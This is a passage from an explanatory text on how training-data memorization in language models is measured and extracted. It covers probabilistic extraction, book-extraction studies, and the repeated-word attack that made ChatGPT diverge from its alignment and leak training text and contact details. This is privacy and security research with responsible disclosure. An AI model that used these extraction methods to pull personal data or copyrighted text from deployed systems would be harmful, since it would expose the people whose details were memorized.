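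Good controls can be hard to find. For example, researchers can't compare Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories with a new one by him that the model hasn't seen, because he died in 1930.

### How many attempts an extraction takes

Greedy decoding gives a yes or no for each passage. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, proposed asking how many attempts a user who samples from the model would need. The tester already knows the true ending, so a single run of the model gives the probability of each of its tokens, and their product $q$ is the chance of success per attempt. The number of attempts $n$ needed for a chance $c$ of at least one success is then

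$$n\ge\frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-q)}$$

A 50-token ending with a probability of 0.9 per token has a $q$ of about 0.5 percent, so a 90 percent chance of success takes 446 attempts. The number rises steeply as the probability per token falls:

| Probability of each token | Chance per attempt, 50 tokens | Attempts for a 90% chance | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 61% | 3 | succeeds at once |
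| 0.95 | 7.7% | 29 | succeeds at once |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 446 | succeeds at once |
| 0.8 | 0.0014% | about 161,000 | succeeds at once |

Greedy decoding succeeds in every row because the correct token is always the most probable one. It would fail if another token were slightly more probable at just one position, as in the *Gatsby* passage.

Greedy tests can therefore understate or overstate memorization. Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia, another family of open models trained on the Pile, on 10,000 Enron emails. The 2.8-billion-parameter version completed 1.3 percent of them with greedy decoding, but unlimited sampling would produce 9.04 percent. If a user wants near-certain success, however, sampling needs about 170 attempts to match the greedy rate.

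The choice of test can reverse a comparison between models. Pythia with 1 billion parameters had a higher extraction rate under greedy decoding than GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion, but GPT-Neo leaked more training data under sampling.

With enough attempts, a model may also produce the right ending by luck. To check for this, Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on spam emails. For 0.3 percent of them, Pythia had at least a 90 percent chance of producing the ending within 500,000 attempts, compared with 4.4 percent of the Enron emails. The gap suggests that luck alone does not explain the Enron result, although spam differs from office mail.

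Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (2026), count how many tokens of a sequence's ending are not the model's top choice. Larger Pythia models missed fewer tokens, in line with the size trend. Chen and Shokri also conclude that about 90 percent of training sequences are partly memorized and escape exact-match tests. That figure is hard to accept as a measure of memorization because their endings were only 10 tokens long. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), which also studies Pythia, likewise questions whether exact matching is a robust definition of memorization.

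### What an average hides

An extraction rate is an average over passages, so it can hide as much variation as an average loss does. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured memorization of 200 books in 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and computed the probability that a model would produce the second half given the first. They counted the second half as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1 percent.

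For random passages from Books3, a dataset of nearly 200,000 books, Llama 3.1 70B had an extraction rate of about 0.6 percent. But it had memorized nearly all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book. Endings that the model would generate with a probability of at least 50 percent covered 43 percent of *Harry Potter*, and when given the first few words of the opening chapter, the model generated a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel in the same dataset, the endings covered less than 0.4 percent of the book even at a much lower probability threshold.

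Half of the 200 books were chosen at random and the other half were chosen deliberately and included popular titles, so the sample doesn't show how common such cases are. In a control novel published after the model's training, no ending reached even a trillionth of the threshold, apart from those in the copyright notice and popular quotations.

Coverage of the books rose with longer prefixes but then began to level off. Parts of one largely memorized book could not be extracted even with 800-token prefixes.

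Memorized text may also be impractical to extract. In the later study with matched comparisons, Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but 100,000 attempts per passage would reliably produce only 12.3 percent of the book.

### Extraction without the true prefix

All these tests give the model the real beginning of a passage, which an outsider may not have. Nasr and colleagues measured how much this matters for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. They prompted it with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia, generated several hundred billion tokens, and searched the Pile for matches of at least 50 tokens. They then looked up the passages that Carlini and colleagues had already tested with true prefixes:

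| | Completed from the true prefix | Not completed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Also came out from random prompts | 1,799 | 618 |
| Did not come out | 3,211 | 11,019 |

The model could complete 5,010 passages when given their true prefixes, and it also produced a little over 35 percent of them without the prefixes. Nasr and colleagues had expected fewer, since earlier attacks had confirmed only a few hundred passages. They concluded that those attacks had probably extracted far more than anyone could verify by hand.

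Random prompts produced the 618 passages in the top right corner, which the test with true prefixes had missed. Nasr and colleagues suspect that greedy decoding caused the misses. Extracting the remaining 3,211 passages may require a better attack, or just more output, since the model was still producing new memorized text when they stopped.

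## Extracting text from ChatGPT and other deployed chatbots

The GPT-Neo experiment showed that random prompts can extract a great deal of memorized text if someone can check enough output. This is harder with commercial chatbots because their developers don't publish the training data, so the output can't be checked against it, and because alignment has trained the models to converse instead of continuing a text.

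### Checking output against nine terabytes of text

The GPT-2 team had searched the web by hand. Nasr and colleagues automated the search using their own collection of text. They merged four of the largest public training datasets (the Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma) and removed duplicate documents, leaving nine terabytes of mostly web text. A company that gathers training data from the web has probably collected many of the same pages.

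To make the collection searchable, they built a suffix array, as Carlini and colleagues had done for the Pile. The index took up 45 terabytes, so they split it into 32 parts and loaded one part at a time. Building it and running all the searches took three weeks on one large machine. They counted an output as memorized if it contained at least 50 consecutive tokens that appeared verbatim in the collection.

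Using this method, the team searched a billion tokens of GPT-2 output and found 165,628 different 50-token strings that also appear in the collection. The earlier team had confirmed 604 passages. The two counts use different units, since one long passage can contain several such strings, but most of the difference comes from checking far more output.

The counts are lower bounds, because a company's training data includes text that the collection lacks. To estimate how much they were missing, Nasr and colleagues searched Google by hand for 494 ChatGPT outputs. They found 150 on the web, but only 70 in their collection. Part of the difference arises because the hand search also accepted near-exact matches. They also estimated that doubling the collection with similar data would add only about 20 percent more matches, too few to close the gap.

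Comparisons between models are less reliable than the counts themselves, because a model whose training data differed from all four datasets would appear to memorize less than it does. Although RefinedWeb is more than twice the size of the Pile, it matched less of ChatGPT's output, so ChatGPT's training data probably resembles the Pile more closely.

### What ordinary prompts produced

A chatbot service adds markers to a user's text to show who is speaking. The model starts writing after the marker for its own turn, so it tends to answer the text instead of continuing it. For example, the team gave gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, the start of a passage about the BBC and asked it to continue. The model replied that the information was incomplete, although it had memorized the passage.

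The team then adapted the random-prompt attack to a chatbot by asking the model to write out a few random tokens and continue. Only 0.02 percent of the 50 million output tokens belonged to a copied 50-token string. This rate was lower than for any other model they tested, including a version of OPT with just 1.3 billion parameters.

OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model tuned to follow instructions but not to chat, produced memorized text at a rate of 0.85 percent, about 40 times ChatGPT's rate. The two models are presumably similar in size, so either ChatGPT had memorized far less or its alignment was keeping memorized text out of its answers.

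### The repeated-word attack

The second explanation turned out to be right. On 11 July 2023 the team found a way around the alignment by asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. The model repeated the word several hundred times and then diverged into other text. Most of this text was nonsense, but some was training data, including one person's email signature with their contact details. The team did not realize at first that the output included training data. Roughly 3 percent of the output tokens were copied from it, which is about 150 times the rate with ordinary prompts and three times the rate for the instruct model.

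Other people noticed the odd behaviour in early August but also failed to recognize the training text. Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. A later version of the paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reported that a patch had stopped this attack, although models could still diverge in other ways.

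The team spent $200 on fees and extracted over 10,000 different passages according to the 2023 paper, or 27,171 according to the 2025 version. The longest passage, a website's terms of service, had more than 4,000 characters, and several hundred others had more than 1,000. The output also included all of Poe's "The Raven", the abstract of a paper in *Nature*, a bitcoin address and fragments of computer code.

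ChatGPT produced over 93 percent of the passages only once, so the total does not come from a few passages repeated many times. However, some passages overlap. Four of the 100 longest contain the same text about the silent film star Harry Carey.

An attacker without such a collection would find it harder to tell training text from text the model made up. When the team used the zlib score from the GPT-2 attack to pick out training text, at best about 30 percent of the selected outputs were on the web.

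### Two figures for personal data

The 2023 paper reports that 16.9 percent of outputs contained memorized personal details, while the 2025 version gives 9.5 percent for phone numbers and email addresses. The figures differ because the team counted different things.

In 2023 they labelled 15,000 outputs for personal details. They used pattern-matching rules to find phone and fax numbers, email addresses and street addresses, and a language model to find other details, such as names, birthdays, social media handles and web links. They then looked up each detail in the nine-terabyte collection and counted an output only if at least one of its details appeared there. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal details, 85.8 percent passed this check.

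The 2025 version counts only phone numbers and email addresses. Automated rules found at least one of these in 1,455 of 15,309 outputs. The count includes anything in the right format, even if the model made it up. The higher figure covers more kinds of information but requires a match.

Neither figure is a count of people. The higher one is about 2,500 outputs, yet Nasr and colleagues write that they recovered the details of "dozens of individuals". Web links and business contacts may account for much of the difference. The check is also weaker for short details than the 50-token rule is for passages, because a common name will almost certainly be in the collection by chance, though a ten-digit phone number is unlikely to be. Both rates apply only to output from the repeated-word attack, so they do not measure how often ChatGPT gave out personal details in normal use.

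### From megabytes to a gigabyte

The team extracted well under 30 megabytes of text in total, since few of the passages exceeded 1,000 characters. The paper's figure of about a gigabyte is an extrapolation.

The team first tried a method named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, which estimates how much remains unseen from how often the results so far have repeated. If a model has produced $N$ memorized passages, counting repeats, and $N_1$ of them have appeared exactly once, then

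$$\Pr(\text{next memorized passage is new})\approx\frac{N_1}{N}$$

Suppose that of every 100 different passages, 93 appeared once, 4 twice and 3 three times. Then $N$ is 110 and the chance that the next passage is new is about 85 percent, so many passages have yet to be found. By repeating this step many times in simulation, the team estimated that ChatGPT had memorized at least 1.5 million different 50-token strings.

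They considered even this estimate far too low. On GPT-Neo, the method gave good predictions only after about 500 million extracted strings, and they had less than a thousandth of that from ChatGPT. They therefore assumed that ChatGPT would keep producing new strings along roughly the same curve as the GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters. This assumption gives an estimate of hundreds of millions of strings, or about a gigabyte.

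The thousands of extracted passages were observed, but the gigabyte is a plausible guess whose weak point is the choice of curve used to extrapolate. In the same paper, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters at first produced new memorized text faster than GPT-Neo, but then slowed down and fell behind. A model's early rate is therefore a poor guide to its total, and $200 of queries shows only the early rate.

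### Why repetition made the model diverge

The attack worked only with words that are a single token. Among these, "company" yielded 164 times as much training text as "know". Because gpt-3.5-turbo's probabilities were not available, the team measured those of the instruct model instead. After 250 repeats of a one-token word, the probability that the model would repeat the word again fell rapidly from 90 percent to below 0.1 percent. With words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99 percent even after several thousand repeats.

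Nasr and colleagues suspect that repeating a word has the same effect on the model as starting a new document. During training, developers join documents end to end with a special marker between them, and the model learns to disregard whatever came before the marker. A long run of one word may similarly make the model disregard the conversation and generate a new document, as it did before alignment. In LLaMA 7B, an open model, the team found that the internal signals for a repeated token came to resemble those for the token that opens a text.

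Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced the cause in more detail in several open models. In each layer, a model updates what it has computed for a token by taking a weighted average over that token and the ones before it:

$$o=\sum_j a_j v_j,\qquad \sum_j a_j=1$$

Here $v_j$ is the information from token $j$ and $a_j$ is its weight. The first token of a text has nothing before it, so its average is just its own $v$. In the first layer, identical tokens all have the same $v$, so a run of them also averages to $v$, whatever the weights. Earlier words in the prompt still have some influence, but their share of the weight shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. Eventually the layer's output for a repeated token is almost the same as if that token came first in the text.

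This matters because one or two neurons in an early layer respond strongly to the first token, and later layers then give it far more weight than other tokens. Yona and colleagues found that long repetition activates the same neurons, after about 450 repeats in the first LLaMA and 4,000 in Llama 3. Switching these neurons off reduced the abnormal signal. The researchers also devised a small fix that stopped the divergence in their examples and changed scores on standard benchmarks by less than two points.

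The averaging argument may explain why longer words failed, since two different tokens usually average to something that matches neither. But Yona and colleagues found that some combinations of different tokens activate the same neurons in Llama 2, so a filter that blocks only repeated words would not fix the underlying fault.

Yona and colleagues acknowledge that none of this explains the copying. Their example of a leak from Pythia is a paraphrase of a web page about 3D printing, so it would fail the 50-token test. In the 2025 version of their paper, Nasr and colleagues made all 12 open models they tried diverge, but the models produced hardly any training text. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia diverged in 85 percent of attempts and produced memorized text in fewer than 0.05 percent. Divergence seems to remove the effect of the chat training, but the amount of memorized text that then appears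 must depend on something else.

The team guesses that OpenAI trained ChatGPT for many passes over the same data, though OpenAI has not disclosed the number. To support this guess, they tested models that other researchers had trained for between 1 and 44 passes, and extracted a larger share of the training data from those trained for more passes.

### Why the usual test missed it

Developers usually test for discoverable memorization, which requires true prefixes. Nasr and colleagues could not do this directly because they had no access to ChatGPT's training data, but the attack had just supplied some of it. They took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted, gave each model everything except the last 50 tokens, and asked for the rest:

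| Model | Exact ending | Exact or nearly exact |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo (chatbot) | 3.5% | about 7.5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 75% | 84% |

When given the true prefixes of passages it had produced under the attack, the chatbot failed to complete more than 90 percent of them. A tester who relied on true prefixes would have concluded that it had memorized very little. Discoverable memorization, which is measured this way, is therefore not even a rough upper bound on what an attacker can extract from an aligned chatbot.

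ChatGPT and the instruct model had memorized the same passages even though OpenAI probably tuned them on different data, so they most likely learned the passages in the original training they share. Alignment had suppressed the text without removing it. The 75 percent figure is not a general rate, because the team tested only the longest passages that had already leaked. It still suggests that testing the base model would have revealed the problem, but outsiders could not run that test because OpenAI never released the model.

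### Other models and later attacks

The repeated-word attack did not work on GPT-4 and had a small effect on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini diverged in 44 percent of 3,750 attempts, and 0.35 percent of the tokens in those outputs were copied from a total of 23 documents. The attack cost $113. These results do not show that either model had memorized less than gpt-3.5-turbo, because the attack, like a prefix test, can fail to extract text that a model has memorized.

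Nasr and colleagues also found that further training can make aligned chatbots, including GPT-4, copy training text again. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu and Mireshghallah, 2026) reports a similar effect in three newer models. Cooper rejects its headline figure of 85 to 90 percent of a book because it counts matches of only five words.

### Books from four chatbots of 2025

The best evidence on more recent chatbots comes from Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*. In August and September 2025, they gave four commercial models the opening words of well-known books and tried to obtain the rest. Llama 3.1 70B had largely memorized most of these books in the earlier study of open models.

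Long outputs rarely match a book perfectly, so the team used a measure that tolerates small differences. They joined matching stretches that only a few words separated, and discarded any joined stretch with fewer than 100 matching words. They then divided the matching words that remained by the length of the book. Text in the wrong order did not count. For the first *Harry Potter* book, the results were:

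| Model | Share of the book | Longest stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

Even the 4 percent extracted from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words, compared with roughly 700 words for the longest passage from the 2023 attack on ChatGPT. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced at least 94 percent of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*.

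Ahmed and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the models. They used different settings for each model, chosen to extract the most text, and mainly report the best run. GPT-4.1's run ended in a refusal after the first chapter, and a more intensive attempt extracted more. *Harry Potter* was also an extreme case, since most runs on books still in copyright yielded 10 percent or less.

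As a control, the team tried to extract a novel published in July 2025, after the models were trained, and obtained nothing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel in a widely used training dataset, also yielded nothing. The length of the matches is much better evidence, because no model could produce thousands of words of a particular novel in order just by predicting plausible English.

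The team notified the four companies on 9 September 2025. Three months later, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. The *Harry Potter* run on Claude cost about $120, so this was not a cheap way to obtain a book. Famous novels are on the web in many copies and are widely quoted, so the results do not show that these chatbots had memorized anything as rare as Marta Quill's phone number.

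### What developers report

In its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google says that memorization rates were lower than in its earlier models and that it observed no personal information in the memorized outputs. Yet Ahmed and colleagues extracted three quarters of a novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both results can be true because Google measured the share of a large sample of outputs that matched the training data, and a few heavily memorized books would hardly affect that share.

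Exact matches also capture a shrinking share of memorized text. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of open models from Google, reports about 24 times as much approximate memorization as exact memorization. Google again found no personal information in the memorized outputs, using a detection tool that it says tends to flag too much. But such a search covers only the text that the prompts drew out, and the ChatGPT experiment showed that a prompt can miss much of what a model has memorized.

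*Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes precautions taken before and during training for the next generation of models. Google filtered the training data to remove certain personal information and to reduce "the risk of recitation", meaning word-for-word copying. Filtering should help with both, but measuring how much requires testing the finished models.
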